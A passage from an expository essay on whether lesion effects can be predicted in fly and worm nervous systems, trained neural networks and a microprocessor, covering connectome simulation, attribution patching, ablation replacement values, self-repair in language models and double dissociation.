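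One of those tests shows why a simulation can do better than counting synapses. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Despite the similar counts, the model predicted that only the first group would activate the neuron strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed it. The second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit the grooming neuron. In the simulation, silencing those three allowed the second group to activate the grooming neuron, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested this prediction in flies.

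### What the wiring leaves out

The model's mistakes were partly due to missing information. No neuron in the simulation fires until the experimenter activates some, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. In a real fly, a neuron called Phantom may trigger feeding by inhibiting a second inhibitory neuron, which releases a third from inhibition. The model couldn't reproduce this because the second neuron was already silent.

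It also failed to predict that flies need a cell type called Usnea to feed normally. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, small proteins that can carry signals between neurons not connected by a synapse. In Usnea only, they reduced the activity of a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, and this impaired feeding in the same way as silencing the cells did.

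Even a correct map of synapses can leave the direction of a lesion's effect open. Suppose that neuron A adds 1 to C's activity through a direct connection and also acts on C through B:

| B's effect on C | C's activity with B | C's activity without B |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Subtracts 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| None, because A's signal is too weak to make B fire | 1 | 1 |

Silencing B reduces C's activity by a third, doubles it, or leaves it unchanged, although the connections are the same in each case. The control method would classify B as unnecessary in all three cases because A can still control C directly. To predict the different outcomes, the analyst also needs to know the sign and strength (or gain) of B's effect and the state of the network when B is silenced.

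Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how much such gaps matter. They used light to stimulate one neuron at a time in the heads of 113 worms while recording calcium activity from the others. They got data on 23,433 neuron pairs, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. These changes include indirect effects, so Randi and colleagues compared them with a simulation in which signals could travel along every path in the wiring diagram.

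Pairs with a large simulated response tended to have a larger measured one. But the simulation predicted the sizes of the responses so poorly that *R*² was below zero, meaning that predicting the average response for every pair would have given smaller errors. Adjusting the signs and strengths of the connections to fit the data improved the agreement, but it was still poor, so incorrect weights were not the only problem.

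Some of the missing influence travels outside synapses. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it activated three types of neurons that the wiring-based simulation predicted would not respond. These responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, often within seconds. The wiring-based simulation also matched the mutants better than it matched normal worms, as expected if it omits this form of communication.

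In 2018, Towlson and colleagues noted that the control method could include signals missing from the wiring diagram once someone had mapped them. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues have since published a map of neuropeptide signals in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023). Adding this map to the wiring diagram could help explain lesion effects that the method missed, although the strength of each signal would still be unknown.

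Internal state is harder to map because it changes. In Randi and colleagues' recordings, the same pair of neurons could respond on one trial and not on the next, and even the sign of the response could differ. Conditions also mattered in the echo state network described earlier, where one node's influence followed the wiring only under poor settings.

These results don't necessarily contradict the successful predictions for movement and feeding, because the studies tested different things. Yan and Shiu mostly predicted whether a neuron would affect one well-defined behaviour. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response across thousands of pairs, in immobilized worms from a strain that moves less than normal. Stimulation also isn't the reverse of silencing, because activating a neuron that is quiet during a task can have a large effect even when removing it has none. The poor match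 is a good reason to doubt predictions of exact lesion effects, but it doesn't measure how inaccurate those predictions are.

### Combining the map with stimulation

In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) propose measuring directly how strongly each neuron affects every other neuron, and using the wiring diagram to reduce the data this requires. They call the table of these effects the "effectome".

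The experimenter stimulates a neuron X with a laser whose brightness varies at random. Suppose that the laser signal L and a hidden signal Z are independent and both have variance 1, and that

X = L + Z and Y = *b*X + Z + noise,

with Y measured one step later. Z is a hidden common cause, so an ordinary regression of Y on X gives *b* + 0.5 instead of *b*. But L is independent of Z, so any relationship between L and Y must come through X. Dividing the covariance of L and Y by the covariance of L and X gives exactly *b*. Statisticians call L an instrumental variable.

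This removes the problem of hidden common causes but needs a lot of data, since a fly has more than ten billion pairs of neurons. Only about 0.01% of the pairs share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues therefore start by assuming that one neuron's effect on another is roughly proportional to the number of synapses between them, with a sign that depends on the neurotransmitter. They then use the data to correct this assumption, requiring stronger evidence to change it for pairs without synapses.

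Suppose a noisy experiment gives an estimate of 0.3 with an error variance of 1. For an unconnected pair, with an assumed effect of 0 and a variance of 0.01, the combined estimate is 0.003. For a pair with an assumed effect of 0.5 and a variance of 0.51, it is 0.43. If both pairs really have an effect of 0.3, the assumptions based on the wiring have made the first estimate too low and the second too high. With an error variance of 0.001, the estimate for the unconnected pair would be 0.27, so enough data can reveal an influence that the wiring diagram omits, such as one through neuropeptides.

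Pospisil and colleagues tested the method in simulations of the whole fly brain. Adding the wiring diagram to the stimulation data reduced the error to a tenth or less of the error from the same amount of stimulation data alone, even though they had deliberately added errors to the diagram. They also used the diagram to decide where to begin. For each of the ten activity patterns that should persist most strongly, about 50 neurons account for three-quarters of the pattern, which is few enough to stimulate and record.

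An experimenter could use a finished effectome to simulate lesions, but its estimates may not apply to a change as large as silencing a neuron. The method estimates the effect of a small change around the brain's current state, which is why Pospisil and colleagues recommend stimulating as gently as possible. Experimenters would therefore need to test the effectome's predictions against actual lesions. So far, the evidence for the method comes from simulations.

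### Wiring compared with recordings

Newer maps allow such predictions for more behaviours. Shiu and colleagues' map covered only the brain, so they couldn't use their model to trace commands into the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2025) presents the first map to join the two in an adult fly. The wiring suggests that muscles respond mainly to sensory cells in the same part of the body, and that single neurons running between brain and cord can often influence several parts. Silencing one of those neurons and measuring the movement of each part would directly test its influence.

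It is hard to tell whether wiring predicts the effects of lesions better than activity does, because the studies used different animals, tasks and scores. Seth's abstract gives no success rate to compare with the nine correct predictions out of 11 in flies. In Randi and colleagues' study of worms, measured responses to stimulation predicted correlations in spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, but this comparison did not involve lesions.

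The fly's response to water allows a small comparison between the wiring-based model and calcium recordings. Six cell types were necessary for this behavior. The model identified five of them, missing only Usnea, and the recordings detected a response to water in four, missing Bract and Roundup. Responding to a taste is a much cruder measure than Granger causality, so this is weak evidence of how Seth's method would have performed. It does suggest that an experimenter with both kinds of data should lesion the neurons that either one identifies.

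## Can the effect of removing units from trained deep networks be predicted?

In a trained deep network, every connection strength is known, and the experimenter can silence any unit and run the network again. Predicting the effect is therefore useful only for saving time, and is sometimes unnecessary. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes silencing 4,065 features (patterns of activity that can involve many neurons) in one layer of a network trained on single-cell data. Testing all of them on 20 cells took 17.7 hours on one Apple chip.

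Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron responds to every token separately. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion such responses to a text of 1,024 tokens in a model with 70 billion parameters. Silencing them one at a time would take 2.7 billion runs for that text alone.

A method that needs less computation uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change per unit of change in a neuron's activity. One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradient for all neurons at once. But the gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it may not accurately predict the effect of a lesion, which is usually a large change.

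### Early predictions from curvature and selectivity

Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, used derivatives to decide which weights a network could do without. They defined a weight's saliency as the rise in training error that follows its deletion. If a weight changes by *δ*, the error changes by approximately

*gδ* + ½*hδ*²,

where *g* is the slope of the error with respect to that weight and *h* is the second derivative, or curvature. At the end of training the error is at a minimum, so *g* is zero, and the slope alone would suggest that every deletion is harmless. Deleting a weight of size *u* means setting *δ* to −*u*, which leaves

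saliency = ½*hu*².

A large weight can therefore matter less than a small one. A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 4 has a saliency of 0.5.

Le Cun and his co-authors tested the formula on a network that recognised handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting the least salient weights first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first, and random deletion raised it far more than either. The predicted error stayed close to the actual error until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%.

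After that, interactions between the deleted weights became too important to ignore. Suppose the error is ½(*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> − 2)² and both weights are 1. Deleting either weight alone raises the error by 0.5, which is exactly its saliency. Deleting both raises the error by 2, twice the sum of the saliencies. Hassibi and Stork (1992) reported in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights, and they proposed a method that uses all the second derivatives, including those for pairs of weights.

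Le Cun's team could retrain after deleting weights because their goal was a smaller network. By retraining, they removed about 60% of the weights with almost no loss of performance. In the two-weight example, *w*<sub>2</sub> could rise to 2 after the loss of *w*<sub>1</sub>, and the error would return to zero. A prediction of a lesion's effect has to leave out this recovery. The measured effect also depends on the score used. When the team cut an entire layer from a larger network, the squared error on new digits rose by 50%, but the network misclassified fewer of them.

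Another approach, familiar from neuroscience, is to judge a unit's importance by what it responds to. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selectively each unit in an image classifier responded to one class, then silenced the units. In networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it was only 0.095. Many highly selective units had almost no effect when silenced, and larger networks trained on photographs gave a similar result.

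*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) later qualified this, finding that single units can matter a great deal for particular classes but much less for overall accuracy. Overall accuracy averages over all the classes, so if losing a unit lowers accuracy on one of ten equally common classes from 95% to 45% and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 5 points.

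*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews further studies with conflicting results. In one, silencing units one at a time had not suggested that selectivity helps, but silencing many together did, probably because the units were redundant. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that silencing a unit shows only what happens in a network that trained with the unit present. A network that never developed selective units might learn to do the task another way.

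### Attribution patching

A gradient takes into account what the rest of the network does with a unit's signal, whereas selectivity describes only the unit's inputs. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a way to use gradients to estimate the effects of many activation patching interventions at once. Activation patching replaces a unit's activity on one text with its activity on another.

Take the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". A good model continues with "Mary". If we change the second "John" to "Mary", the right continuation is "John". To estimate how much each unit contributes to the difference:

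1. Choose a score. Here it could be the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". (A logit is the number a model assigns to a possible next token before converting these numbers to probabilities.)
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the activity of every unit.
3. Run one backward pass from the score on the first prompt, which gives the gradient for every unit.
4. For each unit, subtract its activity on the first prompt from its activity on the second, and multiply the result by the gradient.

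If *a* is the unit's original activity, *a′* its replacement and *M* the score, then

predicted change in *M* = (*a′* − *a*) × ∂*M*/∂*a*.

To predict the effect of silencing the unit, we set *a′* to 0. The predicted loss is then *a* times the gradient.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every unit in the model with three runs, two forward and one backward, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each unit. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster for all the attention heads of the language model GPT-2 XL at every position in a 100-token text.

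The gradient also handles some of the earlier cases where Granger causality failed. It is 0.5 for each of the two redundant inputs, which correctly predicts what the output loses when either is removed. The predicted effect is 2 for the steady input and zero for the input that only shared a hidden cause with the output. The gradient comes from the mechanism, so it doesn't depend on which signals varied during a recording.

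### Where the gradient goes wrong

All of those examples are linear. Suppose instead that the output is tanh(*a*), the hyperbolic tangent of *a*, and *a* is 3. The output is then 0.995. The curve is almost flat there, with a slope of 0.0099, so attribution patching predicts that setting *a* to 0 will reduce the output by 3 × 0.0099, or 0.03. The output actually falls by 0.995, because tanh(0) is 0, so an experimenter who trusted the estimate would dismiss a unit that produces the entire output.

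The method can also overestimate an effect. If *a* starts at 0, where the slope is 1, the method predicts that raising *a* to 3 will add 3 to the output, three times the true amount.

Several corrections use information from elsewhere on the curve:

| Estimate of the cost of setting *a* from 3 to 0 | Result |
|---|---|
| Slope at the start (attribution patching) | 0.03 |
| Slope and curvature at the start | 0.12 |
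| Slope halfway, at *a* = 1.5 | 0.54 |
| Slope and curvature, recalculated in five equal steps | 0.98 |
| Average slope at the middles of the five steps | 0.995 |
| Actual cost | 0.995 |

Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from the original value to the replacement. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tested it on networks with known mechanisms and found it much more resistant to flat regions than multiplying the input by a single gradient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the result still depends on the replacement value and the path. A single gradient taken at the midpoint is a compromise that needs less computation. For prompt pairs analysed in both directions, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that the error from using gradients at the starting point is roughly twice the error from midpoint gradients, with the opposite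 sign.

Kramár and colleagues studied two ways in which attribution patching misses important units in language models. One is the flat-curve problem, which is common in attention heads. A head weights each earlier position in the text by how much information to take from it, and these weights barely respond to small changes when they are close to 0 or 1. This can be fixed by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the tanh example, this would mean calculating tanh(0) directly.

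The other problem is that a unit's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a unit raises the score by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the second part by 10%, the total comes out as 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To avoid this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, which breaks up the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They then patch the units with the highest estimates to check them. This catches false alarms but not missed units, so they also patch random groups of the remaining units to bound what they may have missed.

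### Estimates compared with measured effects

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimated effects of connections explained only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by real interventions, and the estimates were about twice as large as they should have been.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, made a broader comparison, covering 14 combinations of model and task. For each one, they took the five components with the largest measured effects and calculated the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the full range of measured effects. The error of plain attribution patching ran from 7% to 69%. They then added the curvature of the whole network's response, either once or in five steps. These are some of the results, where "names" is the John and Mary task and "facts" means recalling a fact:

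| Model and task | Gradient only | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 69% | 66% | 64% |

The correction works very well for names in two of the models. In the third, a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. For facts it barely helps, and the error stayed above 30% in all five models tested, even with five steps. Integrated gradients did no better in the three models small enough to try it on. This is odd, because averaging the gradient over enough steps should give the exact effect of any smooth change to one component. Either the output changes abruptly somewhere along the path, or the estimates and the measurements differ in some way that extra steps can't fix.

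Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. So recalculating the first step exactly, as Kramár and colleagues do for attention, can't remove all of the error.

An experimenter may need only to rank components by their effects. In GPT-2, attribution patching ranked one attention head 27th when its measured effect ranked 7th, and the curvature correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the curvature term to the gradient estimate to flag estimates that may be wrong. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it also flagged 40% of all components, and most of the flagged estimates were not wrong by that much.

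### What to put in place of the missing activity

The measured effect of removing a unit depends on what replaces its activity. The usual choices are zero, the unit's average activity, and its activity on another input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still lists all three, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) found little consensus on methods.

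Suppose that a unit is 4 when a statement is true and 2 when it is false, with both equally common. On a true statement, the three choices have these effects on two possible outputs:

| Output | Intact (4) | Zero | Average (3) | Value on a false statement (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the unit | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 if the unit exceeds 2.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the second output, replacing the unit's value with its average makes the unit look irrelevant, even though it determines the answer. Replacing the value with zero removes the whole signal, including the part that is the same for true and false statements. Replacing it with the value from a false statement tests only the part that differs between them, so it would miss a constant signal that the network needs in both cases.

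Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the choices on one scale. If *m* is the midpoint between the unit's values on two matched inputs, *Δ* is its value on the other input minus its value on the current one, and *v* is the replacement, then the dose is

*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*)/*Δ*.

The dose is 1 for the intact unit, 0 at the midpoint and −1 for the value on the other input. In the example, silencing the unit on a true statement gives a dose of 2(3 − 0)/(−2) = −3, which pushes the unit well past its value for "false". On a false statement, *Δ* is 2 and the dose is +3, so silencing the unit *strengthens* its signal for "false". Two experimenters who both say they removed the unit may have made quite different interventions.

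The choice of replacement value can determine whether an explanation appears to work. Researchers often test a proposed circuit, a small set of connections thought to carry out a task, by replacing the signals on all the other connections. The circuits in *Circuit Condensation* (2026) were found using values from another prompt. When averages were used instead, two circuits for the same programming task scored 0.00, while a third, in a different model, scored 0.92. A prediction should therefore specify the replacement value in advance, and the test should use the same one.

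### Later layers that make up for the loss

The measured effect of a lesion can also be small because other parts of the network compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model with 1,209 factual prompts. They disabled an attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the logit of the model's original answer. When the disabled layer had raised that logit, a later attention layer often raised it more than before, and some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. When the researchers disabled layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes to later layers' contributions.

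Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models running on ordinary text, using a million tokens for some of the models. They compared the drop in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the network has repaired the other 0.3. They found repair in models of several families and sizes. It was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

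Part of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from rescaling, which involves no backup units. Before producing its logits, the model divides its total activity by a measure of that activity's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the remaining activity is scaled up. If the correct logit is 10 and the scaling increases by 2%, removing a head that contributed 0.5 changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The effect also depends on the value that replaces the head's output. On the tokens where one head in a small model mattered most, the remaining activity was scaled up 91% of the time when the replacement came from other text and every time when it was zero.

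Whether a gradient can predict compensation depends on how the compensation works. Suppose that a unit with activity 1 adds 1 to the output, and a second unit restores 0.7 when the first is silenced. The lesion then lowers the output by only 0.3. If the second unit always subtracts 0.7 times the first unit's activity, the total gradient is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and the prediction is exact. If the second unit does nothing until the first unit's activity falls below 0.5, the gradient is 1 and the predicted drop is more than three times the actual one.

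Ahmad and colleagues found evidence for the first kind. In four language models judging whether statements were true, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. They varied the dose applied to these neurons and measured how the contributions of 81 later units and activity patterns changed. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly between doses of 1 and −1. Of these, 52 were "counterweights", which opposed the main neurons' signal even in the intact model. Silencing the main neurons releases this opposition, which looks like repair.

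The researchers could also partly predict the strength of the relationship from the weights alone. The match between a later unit's incoming weights and the main neurons' outgoing weights had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the measured strength. This is promising for lesion prediction, but the study covers only one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose units whose weights linked them to words about truth or falsehood. The relationship is also no longer linear outside the tested range, and setting a unit to zero can easily fall outside that range, as the example above shows.

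### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how one unit acts through others on a single prompt, which a list of effects on the output doesn't show. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs by first training a replacement for the parts of each layer that process every token separately, using features that are easier to interpret than single neurons. On its own, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore add correction terms for each prompt they study to make the outputs match exactly.

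They then hold the attention weights and the final scaling at their original values, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The strength of the arrow between them is the first feature's activity times the total weight connecting it to the second. Finally, they remove features and arrows with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the explanation.

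The graph's predictions are about the replacement model, so the researchers test them by changing features in the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59, and its graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer became 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. So the graph correctly separated the last-digit pathway from the others but didn't fully predict the effect of suppressing features within it.

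Ameisen and colleagues describe their interventions as generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. They report correlations rather than the share of predictions that held. For pairs of features, the first feature's influence on the second, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of silencing the first. A feature's calculated influence on the output also predicted the effect of silencing it better than its activity or its direct arrow to the output did. Effects were harder to predict further from the intervention. One layer later, the changes in the replacement model and the original model pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

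The tests in the individual examples also differ from ordinary lesions because the researchers usually reversed the sign of a feature instead of setting it to zero, and they held the attention weights fixed. Real lesions can change those weights, so a graph could pass these tests and still fail to predict part of a deficit.

Other researchers have since extended the method. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that processes images as well as text, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* automates some of the interpretation, but its planned lesion tests had not yet been run when the project was described.

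### Lesioning a model of active vision

Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, trained a recurrent network that, like Seth's networks, had to deal with a moving eye. The network received sequences of patches from photographs, chosen to resemble the places where people look. Before each new patch, it also received the direction and distance of the eye movement. It was trained only to keep the inputs to its units small, which it could do by predicting the next patch and cancelling it.

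The network learned to track its viewing position in the photograph without being given that position. A weighted sum of the units' activity recovered the horizontal and vertical positions with *R*² values of 0.91 and 0.93. Nortmann and colleagues selected the 22 units, out of 4,096, with the largest weights in this sum and set their activity to zero while the network ran.

Silencing 22 random units made no notable difference. Silencing the selected units significantly increased the network's energy use, so that it did no better than a network trained without information about eye movements. The lesion also changed what the network predicted. In the intact network, the cancelling signal correlated at 0.46 with the ideal signal for the next patch. After the lesion, the correlation fell to 0.05, and the signal instead matched the patch the eye was leaving.

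This is a much clearer success than predicting damage from class selectivity. One possible reason is that the researchers silenced the selected units together, so the units could not compensate for one another. Another is that the researchers measured something that should depend directly on information about the eye's position.

But the selected units were significantly more active than average, so setting them to zero was a larger intervention than silencing random units. Nortmann and colleagues take the high activity as further evidence that the units are important, since the network was trained to save energy. The high activity could also explain some of the difference between the effects of the two lesions. A better control would be to silence 22 equally active units with small weights in the position readout. The experimenters could also rank all 4,096 units by attribution patching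 and check whether the position readout identifies damaging lesions that attribution patching misses.

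## What does a deficit tell us about a unit's function?

A successful lesion prediction shows that a unit affects performance. Researchers usually also want to know what the unit does, and they often argue from "removing X impairs Y" to "X does Y". That argument has several steps:

1. Performance on Y falls after the lesion.
2. The fall comes from losing what X itself did for Y, and not from a disturbance that the lesion caused elsewhere.
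3. X's contribution is specific to Y, unlike that of a power supply, which every task needs.
4. X carries out Y, or an identifiable part of it.

Only the first step is an observation. The deficit alone doesn't establish any of the others.

### Gregory's radio

In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, the British psychologist Richard Gregory used a radio to illustrate the problem. If someone takes out a part, the radio may howl, but that doesn't make the part a howl suppressor. Removing it leaves a different system, in which every other part works differently because its surroundings have changed. Gregory accepted that functions have rough locations in the brain, but he objected to working out what each piece does by removing it. He said he had already made this argument in his first paper, at an early meeting on cybernetics.

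A radio can howl when some of its output leaks back to the input and comes out stronger each time. Suppose each trip round this loop multiplies the sound by 1.2, but a second loudspeaker in the next room draws enough power to reduce the factor to 0.6. Stray noise then dies away, but if someone unplugs the second speaker, the noise becomes 38 times as strong after 20 trips. The second speaker did prevent the howl, but its function is to play sound in the next room, and nobody could work that out from the noise in the first room.

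### Two lesions and two tasks

Neuropsychologists try to establish the third step, specificity, with a double dissociation. This requires one lesion that impairs one task but not another, and a second lesion that does the reverse. The standard example, given in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, is that damage to Broca's area impairs speaking while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech. Researchers conclude that the two areas work fairly independently. According to a classical view, this conclusion is valid only if the brain consists of separate modules.

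In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) tested this reasoning on a simulated network of the cortex and thalamus. They damaged parts of the network, calculated how much activity fell throughout it, and examined what they would conclude from each conventional type of inference. Every type, including double dissociation, readily led them to assign functions to the wrong structures.

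Suppose, for example, that region C both detects faint sounds and tells loud sounds apart. It receives a background input of 2 from elsewhere. Region A adds 2 to this input, and region B subtracts 2. If the total background is below 1, faint sounds don't reach C's threshold. If it is above 3, C is already so active that all loud sounds have the same effect.

| Lesion | Background input to C | Detects faint sounds | Tells loud sounds apart |
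|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| A | 0 | No | Yes |
| B | 4 | Yes | No |
| A and B | 2 | Yes | Yes |

C handles both faint and loud sounds, and neither A nor B receives any information about sound. Yet lesioning A and B separately produces a perfect double dissociation, which suggests that A handles faint sounds and B handles loud ones. Only lesioning A and B together, which has a paradoxical effect, reveals that this inference is wrong. As Fakhar and Hilgetag point out, a double dissociation still consists of lesions made one at a time.

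Young and colleagues concluded that knowing a network's connections is necessary for reliable inference but not sufficient. In the example, a wiring diagram would show that A and B both connect to C, but not that they supply only background. They also developed a more formal way of reasoning from lesions and applied it to a simple network that turns towards a stimulus. The network reproduced normal behaviour, the effect of a lesion, and the paradoxical recovery after a second one. In this network, lesions gave detailed and reliable information about which structures contributed to which functions. So lesions can support claims about function, at least when the network is simple and the analyst knows how it is connected.

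### Lesioning a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. It ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed 3,510 transistors and their connections from the images. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games.

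Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours. They ran ten seconds of each without a player. They lesioned a transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. They counted a game as lost if the chip failed to draw the first frame.

| Games stopped by the lesion | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
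| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| None | about 1,565 | 45% |

The 186 transistors in the third row carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as a neuroscientist might, that they include "Donkey Kong transistors" and "Space Invaders transistors".

A circuit for adding numbers shows how a general-purpose part can appear to belong to one game. When people add 27 and 35 on paper, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens, and a binary adder does the same between its own digits. Consider the signal that carries a 1 into the binary digit worth 16:

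| Carry signal | Result of 9 + 8 | Result of 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 17 | 7 |
| Stuck at 1 | 17 | 23 |
| Stuck at 0 | 1 | 7 |

Suppose that one game has to add 9 and 8 before it can draw its first frame, while another has to add 3 and 4. Only the second game fails if the carry signal is stuck at 1, and only the first fails if it is stuck at 0. The signal would therefore seem to be specific to one game or the other, depending on the value at which the experimenter fixed it. Jonas and Kording forced transistors on but never off, so their 186 transistors may be specific to the type of lesion as well as to the game.

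### Granger causality on the same chip

Jonas and Kording also looked for causal links between five regions of the chip. They averaged the switching of the transistors in each region, to imitate brain recordings that pick up many neurons at once, and took 100 samples of one millisecond from each game. They computed conditional Granger causality with 20 past steps, where BIC levelled off.

Two of the regions belonged to the decoder, which turns each instruction into control signals. The other three contained status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero; registers, which hold numbers in use; and the accumulator, a register that collects the results of arithmetic.

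The analysis correctly inferred that the registers affect the accumulator and that the decoder affects the status bits. But in Donkey Kong it also linked the two parts of the decoder, which work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the link from the accumulator to the registers. The chip's wiring is the same in every game, so the differences between the graphs reflect what the chip was doing at the time.

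Jonas and Kording didn't test Seth's claim that causal graphs predict the effects of lesions. Their Granger links joined whole regions, while their lesions affected single transistors, and they didn't use the links to predict the lesions' effects.

Even a graph that predicted every deficit correctly wouldn't explain the chip. A correct arrow from the registers to the accumulator is compatible with adding, subtracting or copying numbers. Engineers explain the chip by saying what each part computes from its inputs and how the parts fetch and carry out instructions. Neither the lesions nor the Granger graph provided that kind of explanation.

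Combining lesions with recordings doesn't necessarily reveal what a unit does. *Methods matter*, an introduction to lesion techniques for neuropsychologists, describes how researchers usually first find activity that changes predictably with behaviour, then interfere with it to see whether the behaviour suffers. On the chip, the switching of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly involved in setting brightness. If silencing one of these five also stopped a game, that transistor would pass both tests, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it sets brightness.

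### Is the chip a fair comparison?

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains are slower than chips, work in parallel, and evolved instead of being designed, and that a neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. They advise caution about generalising from a chip to a brain, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has only one type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and the experimenter can record and change everything. They see little reason to expect the same methods to be more informative in a brain.

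This answer is convincing about noise and missing data, but less so about specialisation. The three games run on the same hardware and differ only in their programs, so no transistor could have been specific to a game. Many circuits in animals have much narrower functions. Jonas and Kording mention a single neuron in the fly, H1, whose loss can markedly affect behaviour, and they think that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than the chip. Selective deficits may therefore be misleading less often in brains than in the chip. The chip still shows that a selective deficit can occur without any specialisation for the task.

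Others might object that single transistors are the wrong level for lesions. Removing the entire graphics chip, for example, might separate drawing the picture from running the game. Jonas and Kording accept that this could roughly divide the functions, but they say that locating a function is only the first step towards understanding it. I think the objection is stronger than they allow. Engineers explain a processor in terms of adders and registers, so lesioning a whole adder or register would at least remove a part that their explanation refers to. But an experimenter who doesn't already understand the processor wouldn't know where one part ends and the next begins.

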